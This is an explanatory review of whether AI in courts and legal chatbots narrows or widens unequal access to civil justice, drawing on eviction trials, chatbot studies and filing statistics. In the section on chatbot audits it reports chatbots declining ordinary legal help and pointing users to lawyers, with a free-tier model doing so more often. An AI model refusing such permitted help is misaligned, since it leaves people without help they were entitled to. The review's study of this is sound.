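# Would AI adjudication reduce or entrench inequality in access to justice?

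## Who gets help in court today, and what AI adjudication is

AI adjudication is the use of artificial intelligence to decide a legal dispute, draft the decision, or give the human decision-maker a score or recommendation. Most people with an ordinary legal problem, such as an eviction or a debt claim, now face it without a lawyer, often against an organisation that has one. Supporters expect AI to bring cheap help and quick decisions to people who now go without. Critics expect organisations that already litigate many cases to benefit more. The effect on inequality depends heavily on what AI would replace, and most people without lawyers do not currently get a careful trial with a lawyer on each side.

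Lawyers discuss these questions under the name "access to justice", which has at least three meanings. It can mean being able to file a claim or answer one. It can mean being heard, so that whoever decides the case considers a party's evidence and arguments before ruling. Or it can mean getting the result that a correct application of the law to the true facts would produce. A person can easily have one of these without another. One tenant files an answer on time but gets only a minute in front of the judge. Another gets a patient hearing but loses a case that should have succeeded. A debtor may never learn of the lawsuit, even though the judgment is for the amount they actually owe.

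Records of filings and responses show fairly well who gets into court. It is much harder to measure whether courts reach the right result, because their records seldom include an independent assessment of who should have won. Sargeant (2026), in *Artificial intelligence & justice*, an evidence review for the Nuffield Foundation, makes this point about legal data generally, and adds that the people the system serves worst are probably the least visible in that data.

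### The justice gap

The standard figure for unmet legal need in the United States comes from *The Justice Gap* (2022), a survey report by the Legal Services Corporation, the country's largest funder of civil legal aid, which Congress created in 1974. According to a legal aid provider's summary of the survey, PSLS's *2022 Justice Gap Report* (2022), low-income Americans got no legal help, or not enough, for 92% of their substantial civil legal problems, and 74% of low-income households had at least one such problem within a year. The Corporation has no newer survey, and its *LSC says $2 billion needed* (2026) still cites the 92% figure. *LSC says $2 billion needed* also gives the income limit for the Corporation's help, which is $41,250 a year for a family of four.

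Programmes funded by the Legal Services Corporation turn away 49% of eligible applicants, or 1.8 million people a year. Of the people they help, 29% get full representation and the rest get advice or a brief service. These figures come from the Corporation's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, which it wrote to persuade Congress to spend more, but they are simple counts. Multiplied together, the two percentages imply that roughly one eligible applicant in seven gets a lawyer for the whole case.

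The Legal Services Board, which oversees the regulators of lawyers in England and Wales, surveyed 17,688 people in 2023 and found that 32% of those with a legal need had not had it met. This figure is not directly comparable with the American 92%, which is a share of the problems of poor households rather than a share of people at all incomes. The British survey is more useful on causes. People without professional help most often said that they could find nobody able or willing to give it. Of all the answers in the survey, those most strongly associated with unmet need were not knowing where to find good information and not understanding one's rights at the outset. If this lack of knowledge is a large part of the problem, a free tool that explains the law could help a good deal.

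The World Justice Project, a research organisation in Washington, estimates that 1.4 billion people worldwide have unmet civil justice needs. Its estimate under a broader definition is 5 billion, so these figures indicate only the order of magnitude of the global total.

### When only one side has a lawyer

The common claim that three in four American civil cases involve a party without a lawyer comes from the National Center for State Courts (2015). The study examined 925,344 non-family cases that 152 courts in ten urban counties closed between July 2012 and June 2013. At least one party, usually the defendant, was self-represented in 76% of them. The sample covered about 5% of the country's state civil caseload and included no rural counties, and the data are now old.

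Newer data from Colorado show the imbalance more clearly because they separate the two sides. The Colorado Judicial Branch's *Cases and Parties without Attorney Representation in Civil Cases* (2026) covers cases filed between July 2025 and June 2026. In the county courts, whose civil cases are mostly debt collection and evictions, 17% of the parties who filed had no lawyer, compared with 96% of the parties who had to respond. The data exclude Denver, and some defendants in the later cases may since have hired a lawyer. In family cases, the two sides were nearly equal, with 76% of filing parties and 74% of responding parties lacking a lawyer. So although many people in Colorado go to court without a lawyer, the imbalance arises in cases where a business or landlord sues an individual.

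England and Wales have a similar but smaller gap in legal representation between claimants and defendants. Both sides had lawyers in 39% of the claims that defendants contested in the last quarter of 2025, only the claimant did in 41%, and only the defendant did in 3%, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Civil Justice Statistics Quarterly* (2026).

Those are the contested claims, but most claims are never contested. If a defendant does not answer the claim or appear in court, the claimant can ask for a default judgment, which the court grants without hearing the other side. It has the same force as a judgment after trial, so the claimant can go on to take money from the defendant's wages or bank account. Legal Futures' *Record number of claims lodged at the county court* (2026) reported that the county courts of England and Wales received a record 571,250 claims between April and June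 2026 and gave 368,000 judgments, 94% of them by default. In the same three months, according to the Law Gazette, defendants contested 82,000 claims and 12,000 went to trial. That is about 29 default judgments for every trial.

A default judgment may still be correct. Many defendants owe the money, know it, and see no point in turning up. Others have a defence but never use it. Some never receive the papers. The National Center for State Courts cites a study of two New York counties in which process servers handed the documents to the defendant in person in only 6% of debt cases. Cost deters others. Three-quarters of the judgments in the Center's sample were for less than $5,200, and a lawyer would often have charged more than that to fight the claim. Court statistics don't distinguish debtors who had no defence from those who never heard of the case, but they do show that courts typically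 enter civil judgments without hearing from the defendant.

### Why repeat players win before a neutral judge

The best-known explanation of who gains from this system is legal scholar Marc Galanter's 1974 essay, *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*. Galanter started from the parties, rather than from the rules as most analysts do, and sorted them by how often they litigate. One-shotters, such as a divorcing spouse or a person injured in a car accident, rarely go to court and have a lot at stake when they do. Repeat players, such as an insurer or a finance company, run many similar cases over time. Galanter argued that repeat players have an advantage even when the judge and the statute are fair.

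Repeat players expect disputes, so they write contracts and leases with them in mind, keep the records they will need in court, and have specialists ready, whose cost they spread over thousands of cases. They also know the clerks and local practices. A one-shotter has to learn all of this from scratch for a single case.

Handling many cases also makes a party's overall result more predictable. If an insurer faces 1,000 independent claims, each for $20,000 and each with an even chance of success, it can expect to pay about $10 million, and the actual total will seldom differ from that by more than a few per cent (the standard deviation is about $316,000). Each claimant, however, will get either $20,000 or nothing, so one who is behind on the rent may sensibly accept $8,000 today. If all of them do, the insurer pays $8 million, which is $2 million less than it could expect to pay if the claims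 were decided in court.

Repeat players can also choose which cases to settle. When a dispute seems likely to set an unwelcome precedent, the insurer can pay that claimant well to settle before the court rules. When the facts are favourable, it can fight all the way to an appeal. Galanter called this playing for rules. One-shotters can hardly do this, because a person who receives a full offer has no reason to refuse it for the benefit of strangers with similar claims. Over the years, the published decisions come to favour the repeat player, even though each judge decided each case honestly. Repeat players can also lobby for the rules they want, and they have the staff to make use of them afterwards.

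Court procedure adds to this, because a judge in an adversarial system mostly waits for the parties to bring evidence and raise defences. A party who does not know that a defence exists usually loses it. Galanter therefore expected little from new rights on paper and more from measures that change the parties: funding legal services, spreading legal knowledge, and organising scattered individuals into groups that can act as repeat players.

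Galanter described his essay as a rearrangement of commonplaces and unsystematic gleanings, and labelled it speculation in the subtitle. Researchers have tried to test it ever since, and Kritzer and Silbey (2003) collected ten of the later articles in *In Litigation*. *A Classic at 25* (1999), a commentary in the journal that had published the original, is the most sceptical. It concluded that after 25 years nobody had shown that repeat playing matters to litigation, and that it was still unclear whether the "haves" do come out ahead there. The theory is hard to test partly because, if repeat players settle their weak cases, they will win most of the cases that remain. A researcher who counts verdicts therefore cannot tell whether repeat players have a real advantage or just choose stronger cases to take to trial.

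Evidence from outside that debate fits Galanter's argument rather well. Reformers created small claims courts so that ordinary people could bring modest cases without a lawyer. But in the National Center for State Courts sample, lawyers represented 76% of the plaintiffs in those courts. The cheaper procedure had attracted the parties with the most cases to bring, and the courts had become a convenient place to collect small debts.

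The theory also leaves open whether repeat players' advantage comes from having more money or more cases, which is hard to tell because they usually have both. AI that makes legal help nearly free should shrink the gap if the cause is money, but it would leave much of the gap in place if the cause is repetition, since a tenant with an excellent chatbot still has only one case.

### What a lawyer changes

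The representation gap, the difference in results between parties with a lawyer and similar parties without one, looks very large in raw figures. People who sued in US federal courts without a lawyer between 1998 and 2017 lost 96% of the time, according to a University of Chicago study cited in the ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*. But lawyers turn down weak cases, so some of those plaintiffs would have lost even with a lawyer. A few researchers have avoided this problem by assigning lawyers by lottery.

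Their results conflict. The earliest trials, published in 1972, offered lawyers to children facing delinquency proceedings in two courts, which the researchers called Gotham and Zenith. The offer cut findings of delinquency from 56% to 40% in Zenith but made no visible difference in Gotham. Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy (2012), in *How Effective Are Limited Legal Assistance Programs?*, recount the original explanation that Gotham's procedure was so informal, and so dominated by the judge, that lawyers could not press their clients' rights.

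In the same paper, the researchers report their own trial with 184 people facing eviction in Massachusetts. Everyone got some instruction at the start. Then 85 were offered a lawyer for the whole matter, and 99 were referred to a lawyer who would help them negotiate on the day of the hearing. The first group received an average of about 12.4 hours of lawyer time, and the second about 1.7. The researchers found no significant difference in who kept the home, how much money was owed, or any other substantive outcome. The trial compared a lot of help with a little, and its sample could reveal only large effects, so it doesn't prove that lawyers make no difference to evictions, though people sometimes cite it as proof. Lawyers also had little to argue about in this court, where only seven of the 137 cases that reached litigation had a hearing with evidence. However, in a companion trial in another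 Massachusetts court at about the same time, Greiner's team found that full representation had a large effect.

A larger and more recent trial suggests a reason for the disagreement. *Legal Assistance for Evictions* (Caspi and Rafkin, 2024) used a lottery to offer a lawyer to 307 tenants in Memphis, Tennessee, and compared them with 833 who got only basic information. In eviction cases there, 91% of landlords and 5% of tenants have a lawyer. Having a lawyer cut the share of tenants with an eviction judgment after 180 days by 22.5 percentage points, from 61%. Halfway through the study, a public fund that paid overdue rent closed. Lawyers could still delay an eviction after that, but the effect at 180 days fell to 8 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Tennessee law gives a tenant who owes rent almost no defence, so without the fund lawyers had few ways to prevent a judgment.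 The closure was not random, so the before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence than the lottery, but its result fits the other trials. In *How Lawyers and Rental Assistance Impact Eviction Cases* (2026), Greiner's interview with the two economists for Proof Over Precedent, Rafkin estimated that the presence of rental aid explains a little over half of the variation between studies.

In Memphis, some of the tenants who lost the lottery entered a second one, through which about 200 got a counsellor, a social worker or law student who coached them but did not go to court or talk to the landlord. Caspi said in the interview that this was not enough to reproduce what lawyers achieved. Coaching is close to what a chatbot offers, but the comparison is weak because many of these tenants heard from the counsellor only long after their case was over.

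The researchers also let tenants choose between a lawyer and cash, at a time when lawyers were no longer preventing many evictions. On average, tenants valued the lawyer at $691, about twice what one cost. When asked why, 63% mentioned less stress and 39% mentioned the chance to fight the eviction in court. Much of what these tenants wanted seems to have been someone on their side during the process, which a count of judgments doesn't measure.

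Providing free lawyers at scale may also raise rents. In *Equilibrium Effects of Eviction Protections*, Collinson, Humphries and colleagues (2024) found that listed rents in New York City rose by $22 to $38 a month within two years after the city introduced a right to counsel for tenants. Landlords, as repeat players, can respond to a new protection by changing the rent they charge all tenants.

### Three degrees of AI involvement

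AI can enter a dispute at three points, and they raise different problems.

AI can help a party to a case, for example through a chatbot that explains an eviction notice or software that prepares a debt buyer's claims in bulk. This is not adjudication, but it affects who gets into court and how well their case is prepared. Some of the effect may already be visible in the United States, where people without a lawyer, excluding prisoners, brought 16.8% of federal civil cases in 2025, up from 11% five years earlier.

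AI can advise a human decision-maker. For example, a judge deciding on bail may see a risk score, which estimates the chance that a defendant will be rearrested or miss court. AI can also summarise documents for a judge. According to Sargeant, a tax tribunal judge in September 2025 became the first in England and Wales to confirm in a reported decision the use of Microsoft's Copilot, which had summarised the parties' documents while the judge did all the evaluation. In Los Angeles, a Stanford team is building a tool that helps court staff check default judgments for legal errors before the court enters them, according to Stanford HAI's *Harnessing AI to Improve Access to Justice in Civil Courts* (2025). This tool could protect people who never appear in court.

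Finally, AI can draft the decision or make it. Scotland's courts say they are not using AI for any form of judicial decision-making, or considering it. In practice, this use is harder to separate from advice than it sounds. A judge who gets a persuasive draft and has forty more files to read that afternoon may sign it with few changes, and a summary that omits a tenant's best fact can settle the case before the judge starts to consider it. Official guidance in the UK treats human oversight as the main safeguard, but Sargeant found no evaluation of a UK deployment that examined whether the oversight works.

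Galanter's argument applies differently at each point. When AI helps the parties, both sides can have it, so the advantage depends on who uses it better. When AI advises or decides, it becomes another institution that a repeat player can study. A company with 10,000 cases before the same system can learn which wording succeeds and adjust its next filing, while its opponent uses the system only once. Whether this happens in practice is largely unknown. Sargeant mapped 45 AI tools in use or in development in UK civil, family and administrative justice, and found no study of what happened to people whose cases the tools had helped to sort, advise on or decide.

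## How chatbots turn a layperson's account into legal advice

A lawyer listens to a client's story and asks about the facts that matter legally. A chatbot user has to supply most of those facts unprompted, often without knowing which ones matter. Daily Journal's *Stanford study spurs Eviction Court reforms in LA County* (2025) opens with a Los Angeles tenant who missed the deadline in his eviction case after a ceiling collapse. Suppose a tenant with a similar problem gets eviction papers and asks a chatbot, "My landlord is evicting me because I'm behind on the rent, but my ceiling fell in. Can he do that?"

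Before answering, a housing lawyer would ask when the papers arrived and whether they are a warning from the landlord or a summons from the court. The lawyer would also ask whether the tenant complained about the ceiling in writing, and whether the landlord has accepted any rent since sending the notice. Depending on the state, any of these facts could decide the case. The tenant knows all of them but has no reason to think they matter.

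### What people leave out

Some of the best evidence of what people type comes from Frank Bold, a Czech legal organisation with a free advice service. For about three months in 2023, it let the public ask legal questions of GPT-4, then a new OpenAI model, and 1,252 people sent 3,847 usable questions. Kuk and Harasta (2025), in *LLMs & Legal Aid*, found that about 70% of the questions contained no facts about the user's own situation. The median question was 117 characters long, roughly the length of the tenant's. Some people typed a single word, such as "rent" or "divorce", while a few pasted in whole documents and email histories.

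The 70% figure is approximate, because Kuk and Harasta used another AI model to sort the questions and did not check the results. The service also allowed no follow-up, so users could not add facts later. Many people have had more practice with chatbots since then. But in 35% of the questions, users wanted advice on what to do, which is hard to give without facts.

Legal training seems to have more effect on which facts people mention than on how much they write. In *LexPilot*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 16 Chinese undergraduates, half of them law students, to read the facts of real civil cases for two minutes per case. The researchers then took the papers away, and the students wrote to a legal assistant as if they were the claimant, asking whether they would win. The two groups wrote messages of similar length, but law students included 86.6% of the details that legal experts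 had marked as key to the dispute, compared with 68.1% for the other students.

Sixteen students are too few to give a reliable estimate of the gap. The task also tested memory, and law students may remember a case better because they know what to look for. A real tenant who lived through the events won't forget the ceiling, but still has to guess whether a part payment in March is worth mentioning. An earlier experiment with a mock online court avoided some of these problems by giving lay people and lawyers the same facts and asking both to draft a claim. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) reports that retired judges, who did not know who had written each claim, rated the lay claims lower on the whole, though there were exceptions in both directions.

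### What the chatbot asks

A good adviser makes up for a poor account by asking questions. Zhang and colleagues gave accounts with essential facts missing to three advanced language models, which told the user about the gap only 4% to 7% of the time. They simply predicted the result in 34% to 41% of cases, and in another 20% to 32% they gave general advice without discussing how the missing facts might affect it. The tenant would probably get a fluent paragraph about landlords' duty to repair, with no warning that the answer depends on facts the chatbot does not have.

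The researchers then measured how much accuracy models lose when facts are missing, and how much they can recover by asking questions. For each of 432 Chinese civil judgments, covering 36 types of dispute, they wrote two conversations between a client and a lawyer, one with the facts that decided the case and one without them. Ten models predicted whether the court had supported, partly supported or dismissed each of the client's claims. They did this from the incomplete conversation, from the complete one, and from the incomplete one after up to three rounds of questions, with another AI model playing the client.

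The score is quadratic weighted kappa, which measures agreement with the courts. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Predicting that the court dismissed a claim it had supported counts four times as much as an error of one category. The eight general-purpose models scored as follows.

| Model | Incomplete account | After asking questions | Complete account |
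|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.431 | 0.518 | 0.646 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.428 | 0.479 | 0.623 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.357 | 0.428 | 0.592 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.382 | 0.436 | 0.553 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 0.381 | 0.369 | 0.518 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.350 | 0.398 | 0.504 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.321 | 0.369 | 0.484 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 0.348 | 0.386 | 0.469 |

Asking questions recovered about 40% of the loss for Claude Opus 5 and about 26% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers had told these models to ask whenever something essential was missing, an instruction an ordinary user would not think to give. Even when the researchers required a question, in about a quarter of cases the best model did not ask a relevant, answerable one in either of two attempts.

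Irrelevant questions made the chatbots' answers worse. In a further test, the researchers gave three of the models some conversations in which the questions had brought out the missing facts and others in which they had not. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.557 when the facts had come out and 0.386 when they had not, which was lower than its score with no questions. The other two models showed the same pattern. A chatbot that asks a tenant several questions may therefore seem thorough but give a worse answer than one that asks none.

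The models were weakest at asking useful questions when the dispute was about an amount of money, and they did relatively badly on finance contracts. These weaknesses matter for people without lawyers, because many are in court over a debt. All these results come from conversations about Chinese law that the researchers constructed, and the simulated client answered every relevant question it could. Real clients forget things, and some don't want to disclose how far behind they are on payments.

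### Whether better models widen the gap

Lou and Shin, both at Yale Law School, argue that progress in legal AI could leave people who have no lawyer further behind. They point out that the usual tests of legal AI use questions in which an expert has already organized the relevant facts and removed the rest. They call answering such questions "legal reasoning" and turning a client's messy story into such a question "lawyering". A model that improves only at legal reasoning mostly helps people who already have someone to do the lawyering. Lou and Shin also cite other researchers' finding that training models to reason made them, on average, 24% worse at declining to answer questions that had no answer.

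In their own small experiment, they took 100 multiple-choice questions from LEXam, a collection of law school exam questions, and degraded them to resemble the writing of people without lawyers. In some versions they put a typing error in every second, third or fourth word. In others they added 10 or 30 sentences about beautiful scenery on each side of the question, or scattered such sentences through it. They tested three small OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4o mini. Accuracy generally fell, but denser errors did not always lower it further, and the models' ranking changed.

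Lou and Shin sensibly present this as a demonstration and draw no firm conclusions from it. On 100 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about five percentage points, so luck could explain some of the changes in rank. The models were also well behind the best available when the paper appeared. More importantly, the experiment tested whether clutter confuses a model when every fact is still in the question, while the tenant's main problem is leaving facts out.

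The Chinese scores allow a rough test of the larger claim. The three models that did best with complete accounts also lost the most when facts were missing, between 0.195 and 0.235, while the other five lost between 0.121 and 0.171. Lou and Shin would predict this, because a well-prepared account helps more with a stronger model. But the losses were similar as a share of the score, between about a quarter and two-fifths for every model. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also did best with incomplete accounts. So the tenant gains from a better model, but a landlord's lawyer who can supply the whole file gains more, which matters because the two sides in a lawsuit are competing.

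After the models asked questions, the gap between their scores and their complete-account scores was only slightly wider for the strongest three than for most of the others. This suggests that the gap depends a good deal on how well models learn to interview people. These figures compare different models at one time, so they cannot show whether the gap is growing. Testing that would require running the same test on successive versions of a model, with tidy and untidy accounts of the same cases.

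### What chatbots will and will not do

Early chatbots often declined to give legal advice and suggested a lawyer. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (Escher, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) examines how far this has changed, using 65 American court rulings on people accused of practising law without a licence. The cases concern immigration, bankruptcy, personal injury, foreclosure and family law. For each case, the researchers wrote a first-person account of the client's problem and three requests for the kind of help the court had reserved for lawyers, such as drafting a document or choosing a strategy. They put these to 23 models released between 2023 and 2026 and collected 26,910 responses.

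Legal advice, which applies the law to a person's own situation, appeared in 58.4% of the responses. The rate ranged from 20.3% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to 88.5% for DeepSeek R1, and newer models gave advice more often. An AI model classified the responses, and its agreement with the researchers' labels was only moderate, so small differences between models are unreliable.

Some differences are too large for that to explain. Claude Fable 5 gave advice 35.6 percentage points more often than Claude Haiku 4.5. Between the two releases, Anthropic removed legal advice from the hazards listed in the document that sets out how Claude should behave. The models also differ in other ways, so the policy change may not be the whole cause. In July 2026, Haiku 4.5 was Anthropic's default model for free users, and Fable 5 was its best model for paying customers. A tenant who could not afford a subscription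 was therefore less likely to get any advice on the case.

81% of responses still mentioned a lawyer or a legal aid organisation, but only 61.5% clearly recommended one. Newer models seemed to do so less often, though that trend was not statistically significant. The drop within a conversation was clearer, with a median of 12.6 points between the first request and the second. The tenant may read "consider speaking to a lawyer" at the start of the conversation and not see it again by the time the chatbot is drafting a reply to the court.

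To find out whether the advice was any good, the researchers asked four lawyers to read ten conversations each. All four found that the chatbots had not asked for facts they needed. One lawyer said that clients in car accident cases talk about broken bones, so a lawyer has to ask about neurological injuries, which the chatbots had not done. Another had read conversations in which a homeowner asked how to stop a foreclosure sale. Several models explained how, for instance by filing for bankruptcy, but the lawyer thought it was most important to understand the homeowner's finances and whether a delay would help, perhaps by leaving time to sell the house for more.

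This problem would remain even if the user had included every fact about the dispute. The tenant asked whether the landlord could do this. A correct answer might be "possibly not", but the tenant most needs three weeks to find the rent and an agreement to stay. Lawyers routinely discover that a client has asked the wrong question, whereas the chatbots in these conversations mostly answered the question as asked. Conversations with chatbots also lack the confidentiality that protects what a client tells a lawyer.

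Only four lawyers assessed the chatbots, some of them recruited through the researchers' own contacts, and some of the worst examples came from an early DeepSeek model that few people would choose now. The lawyers also judged the chatbots against a competent lawyer, whom most tenants will never have. For someone with no other help, it is more useful to compare using a chatbot with acting alone, and that requires evidence on what happens after people follow the advice.

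### What people do with the answer

In *Credible, Not Always Correct*, Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) studied 153 accounts that people posted on Reddit between January 2023 and January 2026 about using AI for their own legal problems. In 77% of them, the AI had drafted a letter or a court document. Only 17.3% of the posters said they had checked the advice independently, by asking another model, looking up the law or consulting a professional, though others may have checked without mentioning it.

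In about a fifth of the discussions, the user asked other Reddit users to assess the advice before acting on it. How useful this was probably depended on where they asked. Posts in forums about AI drew an average of 38.4 replies, but only 11% of those replies discussed the substance of the problem. Posts in the legal forums drew an average of 2.5 replies, but 66% of those replies discussed the substance.

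The researchers also recorded how each dispute turned out, according to the person who posted it. People reported a good result in 9 of 18 disputes with an individual who had no lawyer, 31 of 68 with a company or institution, and 8 of 31 with an individual who had a lawyer. Owens and colleagues link this pattern to Galanter's theory of why the "haves" come out ahead.

These are self-reports, and nobody checked them against court records. People who win are probably more likely to post about it, and of the 133 accounts that involved an opponent, only five described harm. The groups are also so small that a few posts would change their ranking. The type of dispute may explain part of the difference between groups, because family cases had the fewest good results and are also where an individual opponent is likely to have a lawyer. Results also didn't consistently worsen as opponents got stronger.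 People did almost as well against companies, which can usually afford lawyers, as against individuals without one. Perhaps many of those disputes were over sums that the company would rather pay than argue about.

The accounts are more useful for showing how AI help can work. One landlord waived a fee within minutes of receiving a letter that cited the relevant law. Several people said that a formal letter, even an imperfect one, made a landlord or employer take them seriously for the first time. These letters work partly because recipients don't want to find out whether they are right. A lawyer on the other side can check quickly, and as the letters become common, landlords who receive many may learn which to ignore. Opponents have more reason to check once a case is in court, and Escher and colleagues cite evidence that people who draft court documents with AI do worse there.

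### The Arizona trial

A randomised trial in Arizona tested the effect of giving tenants legal information and ready-made documents without a lawyer. It began before ChatGPT existed, but its website did several things that people now ask of chatbots. Daniel Bernal, then writing a doctoral dissertation on eviction at the University of Arizona, led the work. Stanford Law School's *Eviction and the Promise of Self Help Technologies* describes how his team asked tenants who had been through an eviction to try the materials, and worked on the website's logic with housing lawyers from two legal aid organisations. The team also translated everything into Spanish.

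Tenants in the treatment group received a link to the site, where they could look up their case, explore possible defences, sign up for text reminders and download arguments to use in court. The site would also fill in an answer and counterclaims for them. The researchers expected this to help because they thought some tenants default, or settle too readily, when important information does not reach them clearly.

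Bernal's dissertation, *Eviction by Design* (2019), includes a chapter written with Andy Yuan that found no evidence that the materials improved tenants' attendance or case outcomes. Tenants who got the materials were significantly more likely to owe their landlords more money.

A later paper, apparently on the same trial, looked at which tenants did worse. According to the National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel's *Study finds self-help assistance caused harm for AZ tenants* (2025), the materials made Hispanic tenants more likely to receive a writ of restitution, the court order that lets a landlord remove a tenant. The materials also made tenants of corporate landlords less likely to have their cases dismissed and more likely to receive a writ, and increased the rent they owed.

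Both groups had been doing comparatively well without the website. Hispanic tenants normally had more dismissals and fewer writs than other tenants. Tenants of corporate landlords were 5 percentage points more likely than other tenants to have their case dismissed, and 6.2 points more likely to have it dismissed through an out-of-court settlement. The researchers inferred that corporate landlords often file for eviction to collect rent and will drop the case if the tenant pays. They suggested that the website had encouraged some tenants to resist instead of paying or settling, and that these tenants did enough to make the landlord press for removal but too little to win in court.

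This explanation is plausible but unproven. The trial found no overall effect on case outcomes, and when researchers compare many subgroups, some will differ by chance. The coalition also campaigns for a right to a lawyer, so it has an interest in evidence that self-help fails. Still, the result fits the Memphis trial, where coaching achieved less than lawyers did.

Legal aid lawyers had helped build the website in the trial. If their information was sound and tenants still ended up worse off, a more accurate chatbot would not necessarily prevent the same harm. The tenant with the fallen ceiling, for example, might have phoned the landlord, offered part of the rent and stayed. After talking to a chatbot, the tenant might instead file an answer listing three defences, then go to the hearing without photographs or witnesses. The landlord's lawyer, who has handled hundreds of such cases, would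 then have a reason to stop negotiating.

A chatbot could do better than the Arizona website by asking whether the tenant has any money, explaining that a settlement may be worth more than a defence, and continuing to help until the hearing. The foreclosure conversations in the audit suggest that current models do not reliably do this. The trial also shows that the number of tenants who file an answer is a poor measure of success on its own, because a tool could raise that number while more of its users lost their homes.

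### Tools with people behind them

Many legal aid organisations use technology to bring people to human help sooner or to save staff time. A California website that helps tenants file a response to an eviction case gives them at least ten more days to find a lawyer, according to LAist's *Got an eviction notice*. Its creators warn that it does not replace a lawyer. Blasi, quoted by LAist, expects the site to help more where legal aid is easier to get. If that is right, it will help least in places like Fresno, where about 1% of tenants have a lawyer.

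BarefootLaw, a Ugandan organisation, combines software and staff more closely. It sends out simple legal information by phone, internet and radio, and people with a particular problem can then write or call. Its lawyers handle the cases for free with support from Winnie, an AI system, according to the World Economic Forum's *BarefootLaw*. They do not represent people in court, according to The Round Table, a journal of Commonwealth affairs. BarefootLaw launched Winnie in 2019 to help with about 100 questions a day. Devex's *19 local organizations to watch* reports that a lawyer takes 72 hours on average to reply, that Winnie can cut this to 24, and that BarefootLaw handled more than 10,000 legal problems in 2023. These figures show that many people use the service, but without a comparison group they cannot show how many would have solved their problem anyway.

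In the United States, Chien and Kim (2025) ran a field study of generative AI in legal aid and collected 100 ways to use it. When legal aid staff use a chatbot, someone trained to spot a missing date or an unmentioned payment writes the question and reads the answer. This avoids much of the information loss when a tenant types alone. But the number of people helped still depends on the number of staff, who already have to turn many applicants away.

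### The trials in Los Angeles

Better evidence may come from the Superior Court of Los Angeles County. In 2023 more than half of tenants in eviction cases there filed no answer, and about a third of the cases ended in default judgments. Nearly 92% of landlords had lawyers, compared with about 14% of tenants, according to Stanford University's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court*.

Bernal is now running a much larger trial in that court with Aviv Caspi, one of the two economists behind the Memphis study. The trial, described in *Reducing Barriers to Participation in Eviction Court* (Bernal and Caspi, 2026), is planned to cover 20,000 cases. It compares the court's current eviction notice with redesigned ones and does not test a chatbot. Some of the new notices link to the case documents or to a tool for filing an answer online. Half of the tenants also get text message reminders.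 The last digit of the case number, which the clerk assigns in sequence, determines what each tenant receives. About 40% of tenants file an answer under the current notice, and the trial is large enough to detect a rise of about three percentage points from the new design.

Bernal and Caspi will also record defaults, dismissals, orders for removal and whether the tenant finds a lawyer. If they can link the records, they will track tenants' credit scores, how long tenants stay in their homes and how much money courts award to landlords. They could therefore detect the kind of harm that appeared in Arizona, which they would miss if they counted only answers. The trial is due to end in December 2027.

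A trial in Philadelphia is examining why tenants stay away from court. *Tenant information frictions and default judgments in eviction court* separates tenants who do not know they have a hearing from those who know but do not expect it to help. A reminder might be enough for the first group, but the second would need a reason to think going to court is worthwhile. In places where tenants have few defences, they may be right to doubt it.

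The Stanford team in Los Angeles also plans to test AI directly. Besides its tool for checking default judgments, it is developing one that asks people about their problem, refers them to suitable legal help and explains how to get it. This is easier than giving advice, because whoever provides the help can still ask about the ceiling, the rent and the date on the papers. The tool will only work if the organisation it recommends can take another client.

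## Filing a lawsuit with AI and no lawyer

The tenants in Arizona and Los Angeles were defending themselves, but AI can also help people start lawsuits. The best evidence comes from the US federal courts, which keep national records of who had a lawyer. They receive about 300,000 new civil lawsuits a year, according to the ABA Journal. These either arise under federal law, as many discrimination and consumer credit claims do, or involve more than $75,000 and parties from different states. Most evictions and debt claims go to state courts, which handle over 90% of American civil litigation.

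### The rise in filings

Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, examined records of about 4.6 million federal civil cases filed since fiscal 2005, excluding prisoners' cases and mass litigation. For nearly two decades, cases in which one side had no lawyer made up about 11% of filings. The share was 11.4% in fiscal 2023, then rose to 14.5% in 2024 and 16.8% in 2025. The number of these cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year up to 2022 to 41,490 in 2025. In all but six states, the 2025 count was higher than in any year from 2005 to 2022.

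*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) found nearly the same rise among plaintiffs. Both studies use the same federal database, so this is only partly independent confirmation, but Cohen-Sasson looked more closely at the timing. Before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the share of cases brought by self-represented plaintiffs grew by less than a tenth of a percentage point a year. Afterwards it grew by about three points a year, with no clear jump at the release, and reached 22.3% in the last quarter of fiscal 2025. People gradually learning to use a new tool would produce this pattern, but so would other slow changes.

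The number of cases brought by lawyers changed little over the same period. Most of the new cases therefore seem to add to the total rather than replace cases that lawyers would have brought, although some people may have dropped their lawyers while others hired them.

### When a person files and when they hire a lawyer

Shah and Levy use a simple economic model to explain how AI could have this effect. A person with a possible claim can do nothing, hire a lawyer or file alone. Doing nothing is worth zero. Hiring a lawyer is worth the expected recovery minus the fee. Filing alone is worth a smaller expected recovery minus the cost of the person's own effort. The person files if either way of filing is worth more than nothing, and hires a lawyer if

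extra recovery with a lawyer + value of the effort saved ≥ the lawyer's price.

AI reduces both terms on the left because it makes the work easier and may raise what a person can recover alone. This should lead some people who would have done nothing to file a lawsuit, and others to give up their lawyers.

Suppose a worker has a small claim and a lawyer would charge $15,000 to take it. The worker could expect to recover $12,000 with the lawyer, or $2,000 alone after putting in time and effort worth $5,000. Either way, the worker would expect to lose $3,000, so the worker doesn't sue. If a chatbot reduces the time and effort to $1,000 worth and raises the expected recovery to $3,000, the worker can expect to gain $2,000 by filing alone.

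People can do worse in court with AI and still gain from using it. A second worker, for example, has a larger claim, worth $30,000 with a lawyer and $12,000 without one. This worker hires the lawyer and keeps $15,000 after the fee. If a chatbot raises the expected recovery without a lawyer to $17,000, the worker can file alone and keep $16,000. On average, the worker then recovers $13,000 less from the defendant but ends up $1,000 better off.

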